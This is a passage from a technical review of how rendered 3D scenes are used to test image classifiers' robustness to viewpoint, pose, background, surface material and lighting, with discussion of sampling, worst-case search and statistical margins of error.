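- **The share recognised under every view** is the fraction of objects that the classifier labels correctly from all the views in the test.

Suppose two classifiers are each tested on ten objects from five views. The first misses the same two objects in every view, while the second misses two in each view but never the same object twice. Both score 80% at every view, and therefore have the same worst-view accuracy, but the first recognises 80% of the objects under all five views and the second recognises none under all five.

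The share of objects recognised from every view cannot exceed worst-view accuracy, and adding views can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If a classifier with 80% accuracy made errors independently across views, it would recognise 33% of objects from all of five views and 11% from all of ten. The measure is therefore useful for comparing classifiers on the same views, but not for comparing results from different test sets.

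A related measure is whether the classifier's label stays the same, right or wrong. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a mug holding different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, using only views that showed the inside. The classifier gave the same label for every liquid in only 20.7% of these views. A classifier that called the mug a bucket every time would be perfectly consistent, so consistency needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

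### Drawing scenes at random

When there are too many combinations to render, a program can choose each factor's level at random for every image. In 5,000 random images of one object with PUG: ImageNet's levels, each background would appear about 78 times, and each pair of background and texture about nine times. That is enough to roughly estimate the average effects of backgrounds and to notice very large interactions between background and texture. The sample would still leave more than 99.9% of the full combinations untested.

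The precision of the average score depends on the number of images, not on the number of possible combinations. At 40% accuracy, 5,000 random scenes of one object would estimate the score to within about 1.4 points. Rare failures are harder to catch. If one scene in 1,000 causes a failure, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 random images.

A single failure in a random sample is hard to trace because the image usually differs from the others in several factors. The researcher can trace it by rendering the scene again several times, each time resetting one factor to its baseline. If a reset restores the correct label, the failure depended on the change to that factor. If no single reset works, the researcher can reset factors in pairs.

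A design can cover every combination of some factors and sample the others at random. Leclerc and colleagues combined 16 objects with each of 20 backgrounds, then drew the position, rotation and scale at random. Another option is to start from several random scenes for each object and change one factor in each, which keeps the before-and-after comparison without relying on a single baseline.

By design, PUG: ImageNet excludes images with several changes at once. PUG's documentation is misleading when it calls the dataset a random sample of possible scenes, because a true random sample would consist mostly of such images.

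### Searching for the worst case

A search uses the classifier's earlier answers to choose the next scene. It might start with a random scene, try small changes to the angle and light, and keep the change that most reduces the score for the correct label, repeating these steps until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The 3DB library lets users supply their own search rule, although Leclerc and colleagues mainly used the library to study average performance.

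Any failure the search finds is real, and anyone with the same software can render it again. But the search doesn't show how common such failures are. One classifier might fail in one scene out of 100,000 and another in one out of five, and a good search would find failures in both. The share of failures among the images it tried mostly reflects how well the search works. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed some.

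*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars, treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. Searches for individual failures tend to settle on one, such as the most severe, without exploring the rest, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). For example, a search that keeps finding failures in top views might never reveal a separate problem with glass.

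*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can cover all three tasks, because the method also finds failures along the way. When failures are rare, a common approach is importance sampling, which tests dangerous scenes more often and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

In a simple invented case, foggy top views make up 1% of the scenes a camera will meet. A researcher renders 500 of these and 500 other scenes. The classifier fails on 400 of the foggy top views and 25 of the others. The raw failure rate is 42.5%, but weighting each group by how common it is gives a very different answer:

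0.01 × 400/500 + 0.99 × 25/500 = 5.75%

The correction requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs, which can't be learned from a renderer. Full factorial sets have the same limitation. They give every level equal weight, so half of Gutbier's images have fog and three quarters have coloured light. The 37.5% score is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't estimate accuracy in any real place.

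### How much could be chance?

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A typical level of the Multi-Factor set has 160 images and 40% accuracy, which gives a margin of about ±7.6 percentage points.

Leinberger drew 1,000 bootstrap samples (random picks from the original results, with repeats allowed) to measure how much the scores varied. The thesis reports variation typically within ±1.5% and leaves the intervals out of its main tables. A range of ±1.5% is about right for an overall score if all 3,360 images are independent, but much too small for the score at a single level of one factor.

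#### Pairing the same objects

When the same objects are shown at two levels of a factor, treating them as two separate groups wastes information, because some objects are easy at both levels and some are hard at both. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 64 of 160 objects in the baseline scene (40%) and 48 of the same 160 under red light (30%). If these were treated as separate groups, the margin of error on the 10-point drop would be ±10.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

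But suppose the same 160 objects appear in both, and under red light the classifier gets 20 wrong that it had got right and 4 right that it had got wrong. Each object then has a difference *d* of −1 if its result changes from right to wrong, +1 if it changes from wrong to right, and 0 if it stays the same. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √n. This gives a margin of ±5.8 points on a 10-point drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

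*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two language models that answer the same questions, and connects it to repeated-measures analysis of variance, which handles three or more models. The same methods work for one classifier tested on the same objects at several levels of a factor.

Bar charts with a separate margin of error on each bar can therefore mislead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that on language model leaderboards, a single error bar per model can't, in general, show which pairs of models differ. An interaction is harder to measure than a drop because it is the difference between two drops. If the two drops have equal and independent errors, the interaction's margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as either drop's.

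#### Many images of few objects

Gutbier's set has 10,752 images for each camera position, but they show only 28 3D models, with 384 images of each. If a classifier doesn't recognise one of the hammers, it will probably miss it in many of those 384 images, so they aren't independent evidence. The margin of error at 40% accuracy is therefore probably wider than the ±0.9 points that 10,752 independent images would give.

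The design effect measures how much information is lost by rendering many images of the same 3D model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of images per model and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results are for images of the same model. With 384 images per model and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 383 × 0.3 = 115.9. The 10,752 images are therefore equivalent to about 93 independent ones.

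| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent images | Margin at 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,752 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 274 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 93 | ±10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 56 | ±12.8 points |

More images of the same 28 models would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number would give no more information than about 93 independent images (28/0.3). Adding 3D models would help much more. On these assumptions, Leinberger's 160 images per level give more information about objects in general than Gutbier's 10,752, although Leinberger's models aren't fully independent either, since there are about three per category.

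Even tiny correlations within groups matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* studied a language-model test with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation in the differences between two models was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, so a typical comparison needed nearly twice as many questions as it would have if the questions were independent.

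The researcher can estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the shared variation within each group to the usual formula, and warns that ignoring groups can make intervals too narrow. When every 3D model has the same number of images, the researcher can approximate this by calculating one accuracy per 3D model and treating Gutbier's 28 accuracies as the data. For a comparison of two views, the data would be the 28 differences in accuracy. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole 3D models, not single images.

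#### Many levels and one baseline

Testing 20 changes against a baseline at the usual 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average if none of the changes has an effect. Ranking factors by the gap between their best and worst levels, as Leinberger does, has a similar problem, because a factor with more levels has more chances to produce an extreme score.

If a model's true accuracy were 40% at each of six levels, with 160 images per level, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst levels when each level used different objects. The gap would be about 5 points if every level used the same objects, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between levels. Chance could therefore explain the large DINOv2 model's 4.4-point gap between lights, but its 25.6-point gap between views is far larger than either estimate.

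A one-factor-at-a-time test also uses the same baseline images in every comparison. If the classifier happens to do badly on them, every change will look less harmful than it is, or even helpful. In Leinberger's results, this network scored higher under all five alternative lights and in the fog than on the baseline. These changes may have helped, but an unusually low baseline score would produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison from a second baseline, such as another front-facing angle or another plain background, would help distinguish between these explanations.

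## How much does viewpoint affect recognition?

The view of an object in a rendered scene can be changed by moving the camera, which changes the viewpoint, or by rotating the object, which changes its pose. Three angles describe a rotation. Yaw turns an object about its vertical axis, like a chair on a turntable. Pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

ImageNet consists of photographs people chose to take, so it has many upright buses and few overturned ones. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used rendered images to test a classifier on poses that people rarely photograph.

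### Random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 best: 20 vehicles and 10 other traffic-related objects, such as a parking meter. They first checked that a classifier could recognise the objects in ordinary poses, rendering each one at three distances and turning it in 30-degree steps of yaw. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, labelled 83.2% of these images correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

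For the main test, a program chose all three angles at random, along with the object's position and distance. It rendered three million pictures of each object against a plain grey background, a million at each of three brightness levels. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 0.29% for the jeep and 49.9% for the umbrella.

Rotation was only one of the causes. The objects' depth varied over a range of 28 units, while the check on ordinary poses used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. At least 70% of the random pictures therefore showed the object from further away than the check did. Parts of the object could also fall outside the frame, because only its centre had to be inside.

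A second experiment separated these effects. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that the classifier had labeled correctly and resampled one setting at a time, 100 times each. The table gives medians across objects.

| Setting redrawn | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of apparent area |
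| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |

Changing only the distance hurt recognition as much as changing only the roll, so the 3.09% reflects the combined effect of rotation and distance. The small angles in the last column apply to starting poses from the random search, many of which were probably close to failing already, and not to an upright bus seen from the front.

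Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. Their renderer could not calculate how a rotation would affect the classifier's loss, so they estimated it by moving each setting *w* slightly in both directions:

slope ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

Here L is the loss for the chosen wrong label and *h* is 0.001. The program then changed all the settings slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, and repeated this for 100 steps. For the median pair of object and label, it reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search. The chosen labels were the 50 most common wrong labels for each object, which made them easier to reach than arbitrary ones.

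#### Did other networks fail on the same poses?

AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed on 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 failed on 99.4%. AlexNet also failed on 99.7% of random poses, so its failure rate is little evidence of a shared weakness. The wrong labels are stronger evidence, because ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more often than two networks guessing independently among hundreds of labels would agree.

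YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects within a picture, is a better comparison. Across 13 objects, it was right on 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognised and 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had missed. The two networks seem to fail on many of the same poses, even though they were trained on different photographs and for different tasks.

### Rotation alone

Abbas and Deny (2022) came closer to isolating rotation in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They chose 17 objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when the object was within 10 degrees of upright. They then rotated each object about one axis at a time, in front of each of two suitable photographs and a plain grey background. They tested 38 networks on the resulting 27,540 pictures.

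Every network did worse on the rotated objects, with accuracy falling by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. These losses are much smaller than the 97% failure rate for random poses, partly because the objects were not also moved farther away. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar trouble. The smallest drop was for EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network that Google had trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student. Its errors included labelling a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine.

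Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture. Combining rotations about all three axes cost a further 6 to 16.5 points, and adding changes of size increased the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted the combined result well for most networks:

P(correct, rotated and resized) = P(correct, rotated) × P(correct, resized)

For example, if a network recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones, the rule predicts that it will recognise 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both rotated and resized. Resizing therefore reduces recognition by the same proportion whether or not the object is also rotated.

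Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on photographs from Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. On 10 categories, the networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower than on a set of photographs with mostly ordinary views. The loss was much smaller than for the renderings, but the videos cover a narrower range of views. Someone walking around a bench films its front, sides and back, but seldom its underside.

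### Tiny changes of camera and light

A classifier may also fail after a change that a person would barely notice. To test this, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on about half a million renderings of objects from 11 categories, with 40 3D models in each. They sampled camera and light settings evenly across their whole range, so no viewpoint was rare in the training data. Every object had the same material and background.

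After training, ResNet-18 scored 75% on new pictures of the 3D models used in training and 70% on pictures of new 3D models. A vision transformer scored 58% and 59%, respectively.

Madan and colleagues used an evolution strategy to search for errors near correctly classified pictures. This method tests a batch of slightly altered settings, favours those that harm classification most and draws the next batch around them. For ResNet-18, changing the camera produced errors for 71% of the starting pictures, with an average change of only 1.83% of the range of camera settings. Changing the lights instead produced errors for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. The vision transformer was more fragile, with errors for 85% when the camera changed and 65% when the lights changed.

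At least a quarter of all pictures were misclassified, so it isn't surprising that many correctly classified ones have an error close by. The results therefore can't be applied directly to a classifier that gets 95% of such pictures right, but they show that even training on every viewpoint can leave errors scattered among the correct answers.

Some of this fragility comes from small shifts in the two-dimensional image. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that shifting a picture by a single pixel can change the predictions of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. When two renderings from slightly different cameras get different labels, such a shift may be the cause. Rendering several pictures within a degree or two of each view would show how often labels change when the viewpoint is nearly the same.

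### Searching real objects for bad angles

Both searches above need a 3D model, and most real objects don't have one. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by using neural radiance fields. These are small networks that learn the colour and density at each point in space from ordinary pictures of an object, and can then render the object from new angles.

A real camera can't be placed at an exact computed position, so a bad viewpoint is of little use if moving the camera slightly fixes the error. Dong and colleagues therefore searched for a whole spread of viewpoints, *p(v)*, with this goal:

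maximise E[L] + λH

E[L] is the classifier's average loss over the viewpoints, and H is the viewpoints' entropy, which measures how widely they are spread. The constant λ sets the weight given to H.

The ViewFool paper tests its method on 100 3D models, training a radiance field for each from 100 pictures. ResNet-50 recognised 80.7% of those ordinary pictures. When the camera could rotate and move within set limits, random search misled ResNet-50 54% of the time, and ViewFool, with λ at 0.01, misled it 89% of the time across its distribution of viewpoints. A vision transformer was misled slightly less often, 48% of the time by random search and 82% by ViewFool.

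The learned copy of an object differs a little from the original, so the researchers also made images of the original objects from the centre of each spread of viewpoints. ResNet-50 misclassified 91 of the 100 objects, and the transformer 88. Without the entropy term, the figures were 87 and 77. The entropy term, which favours a wide spread, therefore seems to have steered the search away from errors that existed only in the copy, most clearly for the transformer.

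Dong and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-V from such viewpoints and tested 40 classifiers on it, and the classifiers' accuracy fell considerably. Because the test set comes from a search for failures, a low score measures performance in bad cases rather than typical ones.

ResNet-50 can misclassify an object from several separate regions of viewpoints, and ViewFool's single cluster tends to cover only one of them. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used a mixture of clusters instead. They built ImageNet-V+, which has nearly 100,000 images, about ten times as many as ImageNet-V. They also made classifiers more robust by training them on the viewpoints they found.

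### Turning, tipping and rolling

PUG: ImageNet gives separate scores for each axis of the camera and the object. The table shows top-1 accuracy for five of the eleven models that Bordes and colleagues tested. Swin is a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows of the image.

| Model | Camera yaw | Camera pitch | Camera roll | Object yaw | Object pitch | Object roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
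| ResNet-50 | 38.1% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 38.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| Swin | 56.0% | 45.6% | 41.8% | 56.9% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| ViT-Large | 52.2% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 52.4% | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| DINOv2 | 45.6% | 41.1% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 39.8% | 35.7% | 51.8% | 29.0% | 26.4% |

All eleven models did best on yaw and worst on roll. Swin scored much higher than ResNet-50 throughout, but both lost about 40% of their correct answers between object yaw and object roll. CLIP lost 49%.

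These models date from 2023 or earlier. Leinberger's thesis of August 2026 includes DINOv3, and compares views from the front and from above.

| Model | Front | Top | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 43.8% | 18.1% | 59% |
| DINOv3, large | 44.4% | 21.9% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.6% | 1.9% | 90% |

Each view had about 160 objects, and ResNet-50 recognised roughly three of them from above. The two DINO models did much better, but each still lost at least half of its correct answers. DINOv3 recognised about six more objects than DINOv2 from above, too few to show that the newer model handles this view better.

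Gutbier's bachelor's thesis found a similar effect in its full factorial set, where accuracy varied by more than 30 points across the eight camera positions. Every 3D model appeared in all eight, so differences between objects can't explain the gap.

#### Did the top view change anything else?

A fair test of the top view would keep the object's distance and visible area the same, which is impossible for many objects. Leinberger's 60% limit on width and height doesn't fix an object's area.

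Changing the viewpoint can also change an object's size in the image. From the front, a floor lamp 1.5 metres tall with a shade 0.4 metres across can fill 60% of the height of a 224-pixel image, or about 134 pixels. From above at the same distance, the shade spans only about 36 pixels. Moving the camera closer restores the size, but then distance varies along with viewpoint. A keyboard instead looks larger from above, because far more of its surface is visible. The background changes too, because the camera points at the ground instead of the horizon.

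The drop from front to top therefore measures the whole change of view, including any change in visible area. A stricter comparison could use the masks that Leinberger saved with the images to select only objects that cover a similar number of pixels in both views. Testing intermediate angles would also help show whether accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly near the vertical. The test set in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) includes such a series, from top to front, and uses 92 3D models under 27 kinds of lighting.

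### Which parts of the object are visible?

An angle doesn't say what the classifier could see. Leclerc and colleagues used their 3DB library to link accuracy to the parts of an object that were visible. With each rendering, the library can save a map from the pixels to points on the object's surface. For any point *s*, they could then calculate:

A(s) = correct images in which s is visible / all images in which s is visible

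Colouring an object's surface by A(s) gives a heatmap. ResNet-18 did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible and better when the bottom rim was visible. Orientation had little effect for nearly symmetrical objects such as a tennis ball, but a large effect for uneven ones such as a drill.

A heatmap can't show that a particular part causes the errors, because parts appear together. Every picture that shows the inside of a mug is also taken from above the rim, often with the handle at an odd angle. The team's test with different liquids in the mug kept the viewpoint fixed, so it shows that the contents affect the answer, though the view from above may also have other effects.

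### People and vision-language models

A classifier's error on an unusual view means less if people can't name the object either. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues gave the same renderings to 24 people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which take both pictures and text (*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, 2024). The test had 147 pictures of 51 kinds of object, without backgrounds. For each picture, the person or model chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing scores 50% on average.

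| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with enough time had no trouble recognizing the rotated objects, taking about two seconds on average. The artificial look of the pictures can't explain why the classifiers scored lower on rotated objects, because the classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on the same kind of rendering when the object was within 10 degrees of its usual pose.

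Ollikka and colleagues used EfficientNet to select the pictures, and it had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones they chose. Networks tend to share errors, so this selection made the set harder for other networks than for people. But even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, people scored nearly 100%, and the best of the five classifiers scored 82%.

Having only two options also makes the task easier than naming an object freely. A person who can't make sense of a picture may recognise a stretcher once the choice is between "stretcher" and "matchstick". The vision-language models had the same help, since their prompt included both labels. The classifiers scored all 1,000 labels as usual, and the researchers compared only the scores for those two labels.

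Gemini 1.5 was close to human accuracy on this test in 2024, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. Gemini's result shows that a model could already handle these rotations then, at least when choosing between two labels. All of these models have since been replaced, and their scores are a poor guide to newer ones. A harder test for current models would require them to name the object without options and would include more views from above.

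### Rare views or hidden features?

One explanation for these failures is that the training photographs contain too few unusual views. Another is that some views hide the features that identify an object, so more photographs would help only a little.

Rolling the camera helps to separate the two explanations, because it rotates the picture without hiding any part of the object. If hidden features were the main cause, roll should do little harm. But in PUG, camera roll cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 26.9%, compared with 38.1% for yaw, which does hide parts of the object. Abbas and Deny likewise found that, for most networks, rotating an object in the picture plane was nearly as damaging as rotating it out of the plane. The Noisy Student networks, whose training included rotated pictures, coped especially well when the whole picture was rotated. These results favour rare views as the explanation.

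To check whether misclassified poses were rare in ImageNet, Alcorn and colleagues took a selection of them and searched about 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same class for the closest matches. They found none that looked similar. However, the search relied on AlexNet's internal features, and a network that can't recognise an overturned bus may also fail to match it to a photograph of one.

When Madan and colleagues trained networks evenly on all viewpoints, the errors showed no clear concentration at particular camera positions. This is further evidence that hidden features are not the main problem, since they should have made errors cluster at the views that hide the most. Pooling different objects could blur such clusters, but the same pattern appeared within several categories.

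Hidden features still matter in some cases. The Noisy Student network confused a hammerhead shark with another kind of shark when the head was hidden, as a person probably would too. When people saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, many of the objects they found hard had their long axis pointing towards the viewer, or their most distinctive part, such as a watch face, hidden. With unlimited time, the same people scored 98.9%, so nearly all of the pictures contained enough information to identify the object, but the classifiers failed to use it.

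In the random-pose test, Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% to 5% of the pictures of three soccer balls. This result fits both explanations, because a soccer ball has neither a hidden side that looks different nor a rare pose.

Training a network on unusual views of some objects doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise unusual views of others. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error was still 89.2%. Thirty objects are few, and the network may have learned to recognise the grey background of the added pictures. But the result suggests that a network needs training pictures of many different overturned buses, not just pictures of one bus from every side.

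The causes of the drop are harder to separate for Leinberger's top views, because photographs from directly overhead are rare and the view also hides the legs of a chair and the stem of a lamp. Asking people to name the same objects from above would show how much of the drop comes from pictures that contain too little information.

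## How much do background, surface material and lighting affect recognition?

Researchers can test the effect of a background without using a renderer, by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* to create ImageNet-9, using ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and musical instruments.

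Some versions of the set hide the object and leave only the background. Classifiers still named the right class more often than guessing would. Two other versions keep the object. MIXED-SAME puts it on a background from another photograph of the same class, while MIXED-RAND uses a background from a random class. The difference measures how much a classifier relies on a suitable background:

background gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND

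Both versions have cut edges and other traces of editing, so the subtraction removes most of the harm that these do.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the background that would do the most damage to each object. With these adversarial backgrounds, a classifier mislabelled up to 87.5% of the images. This worst-case figure can be high even if the classifier rarely fails on any one background. If each background fooled it 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 207 backgrounds would fool it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁷, or 87.5%.

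On average, the object matters more to recognition than the background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or its surroundings, and noise on the object usually harmed recognition more. But for some images the reverse was true, even with highly accurate classifiers.

### What cutting and pasting leaves uncontrolled

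Pasting a dog photographed in low evening sun into an image of a grey street leaves the dog with warm, one-sided light and no shadow. The dog may also be too large or appear to float above the pavement. If a classifier then mislabels it, any of these flaws could be the cause.

MIXED-SAME only partly corrects for this. Two underwater photographs of fish are likely to share the same greenish light, but a photograph of a fish and one of a dog are not, so some of the background gap may come from mismatched light.

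*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as semantic distance increases. Semantic distance here presumably means how unrelated an object is to its surroundings. The paper's controls show the cut-out object on plain black, plain white or random noise. The noise has roughly the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as natural photographs, but contains nothing recognisable. If a classifier recognises an object against the noise but not in a kitchen, the failure is probably due to the kitchen's contents rather than visual texture alone.

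A renderer can light an object to match its background. In the 3DB library, Leclerc and colleagues placed objects in panoramic photographs that also served as the light source, so a mug in a sunset scene is lit by the sunset. But changing the panorama also changes the object's appearance, so a measured effect of background includes some effect of lighting. Cutting an object out and pasting it onto a new background keeps its pixels the same, but they may not suit the new scene.

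### Clutter or misleading context?

When Leclerc and colleagues tested 16 objects in 20 panoramas, ResNet-18's average accuracy was five times lower in a scene called "gray pier" than in one called "factory yard". Recognition of the orange and the lemon depended on the scene much more than recognition of the tennis ball did. Even an average for each scene may not show individual failures. ResNet-18 missed the orange in one mountain scene at double zoom, although it generally recognized the orange easily at that zoom in other scenes.

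The team then rendered a coffee mug in 408 panoramas. The classifier did best in scenes with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in scenes with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". This suggests that clutter was the main problem, since a classifier that relied mainly on familiar surroundings should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs. Accuracy also tended to be lower in scenes with more edges, which the team measured by applying an edge-detecting filter and averaging the brightness of the result.

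In this test, clutter therefore seems to hurt recognition more than familiar surroundings help it, if they help at all. Rooms are both more familiar and more cluttered than mountains, so the harm from clutter could hide a smaller benefit from familiarity. Comparing a messy kitchen with an equally messy forest would separate the two effects.

In some cases, the background seems to have led the classifier to a particular wrong label, as well as adding distracting detail. The second most common label for the mug was "birdhouse" in a pond scene and "traffic light" on a sidewalk. Both labels suit their settings, although neither scene contained the object named.

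The mug was a poor choice for such a detailed study because ResNet-18 recognised it in only 13.4% of easy poses on plain white, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs. An empty background clearly wasn't enough for reliable recognition, and the scenes might rank differently for a mug that the classifier recognises more often.

#### Other scenes and newer models

Gutbier also found better recognition in simple scenes. The best network, ConvNeXt-Large, scored 41% to 42% in two deserts, 39% on a salt plain, 33% in a city square with a fountain and 32% in a slate quarry. The quarry has uneven stone and irregular shadows but few objects that could suggest a wrong label, so its low score again suggests that clutter hurts recognition. The scenes also differ in lighting, so clutter may not explain the whole 10-point range.

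In Leinberger's tests, a living room was the hardest background for the two large DINO models and for ResNet-50.

| Background | DINOv2, large | DINOv3, large | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain default map | 43.8% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Basement | 46.3% | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| Plain desert | 41.9% | 46.3% | 17.5% |
| Rocky desert | 41.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| Forest hills | 40.6% | 37.5% | 21.3% |
| Living room | 38.8% | 37.5% | 7.5% |

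ResNet-50 recognised about 30 of the 160 objects on the default map but 12 in the living room, even though many of the objects, such as beds and bookshelves, belong indoors. The living room was unfurnished, but it had textured walls and shiny reflections. Recognition fell little in the basement, which is also indoors, so being indoors can't explain the drop by itself.

With six backgrounds and 160 objects, chance would often produce ranges only a little narrower than the DINO models' 7.5 and 8.8 points. ResNet-50's 14.4-point range is much harder to attribute to chance. Leinberger also tested a large DINOv2 model that had been trained further on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy varied by 14.4 points between backgrounds, nearly twice as much as the original model's. One possible reason is that ImageNet training rewards a network for using the backgrounds that usually accompany each label.

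CLIP models did poorly when the background changed in PUG: ImageNet. According to *PUG*, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 50.6% on images that vary the object's size on a plain salt flat, and 33.0% on images across 64 backgrounds. By this rough comparison, it lost 35% of its correct answers, while two smaller CLIP-type models lost 38% and 39%, and ResNet-50 lost 17%.

The size images are an imperfect baseline because some show the object at half its normal size. Even so, CLIP's relative losses are strikingly larger. Captions often describe the background as well as the object, so learning from them may encourage a model to use the background. These scores are from 2023, and newer CLIP-type models may behave differently.

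### What is in the mug?

Leclerc and colleagues' heatmaps showed that ResNet-18 did worse on the mug when its inside was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they tested the hypothesis that the classifier relies partly on a mug's contents and therefore does worse when the mug is visibly empty.

This guess led to a test with water, milk and coffee in a mug. ResNet-18 gave the mug the same label for every liquid in only 20.7% of the views. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The test took one person less than a day.

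The result fits the hypothesis, but coffee is also much darker than milk or water, and a dark surface might help just by making the mug's rim stand out. Filling the mug with another dark liquid, such as blue ink, would help separate the two explanations. The test also doesn't show how much of the original drop comes from missing coffee, because it doesn't compare a view from above with a view from the side.

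### Surface material

Changing an object's surface usually hurt recognition more than changing its background. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the best and worst levels of each factor in the two Bamberg theses.

| Factor | ConvNeXt-Large, Gutbier | DINOv2 large, Leinberger | ResNet-50, Leinberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 34 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Material | 24 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
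| Background | 10 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Light | 5 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Fog | 4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The order of the factors depends partly on which levels each thesis included. Replacing glass with cardboard, for example, might have made material look less important. ResNet-50's low accuracy also limits the size of its gaps, since accuracy that starts at 18.8% can't fall by 20 points.

#### Zebra-striped teapots

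Geirhos and colleagues had earlier fused pairs of pictures so that one object's shape carried another's texture. Convolutional networks usually classified these images by texture, while people usually went by shape. Leclerc and colleagues applied the same idea to rendered objects, which look less artificially blended. They covered eight 3D models, including household objects and fruit, with seven animal skins, such as zebra, crocodile and elephant.

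Changing only the object's surface in images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly reduced its accuracy by 90% to 95%, whichever skin was used. The model's new labels usually matched the skin better than the shape.

Because all the starting images had been classified correctly, any change could only lower the score. A useful control would be to give each object a different ordinary surface, such as another glaze on a teapot, and measure how many correct answers are lost. Random sensitivity to change seems unlikely to explain most of such a large drop, especially as the wrong labels tended to match the new surface. But the experiment measures the effect of strongly misleading surfaces, which are rare in practice.

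#### Plain paint, patterns and glass

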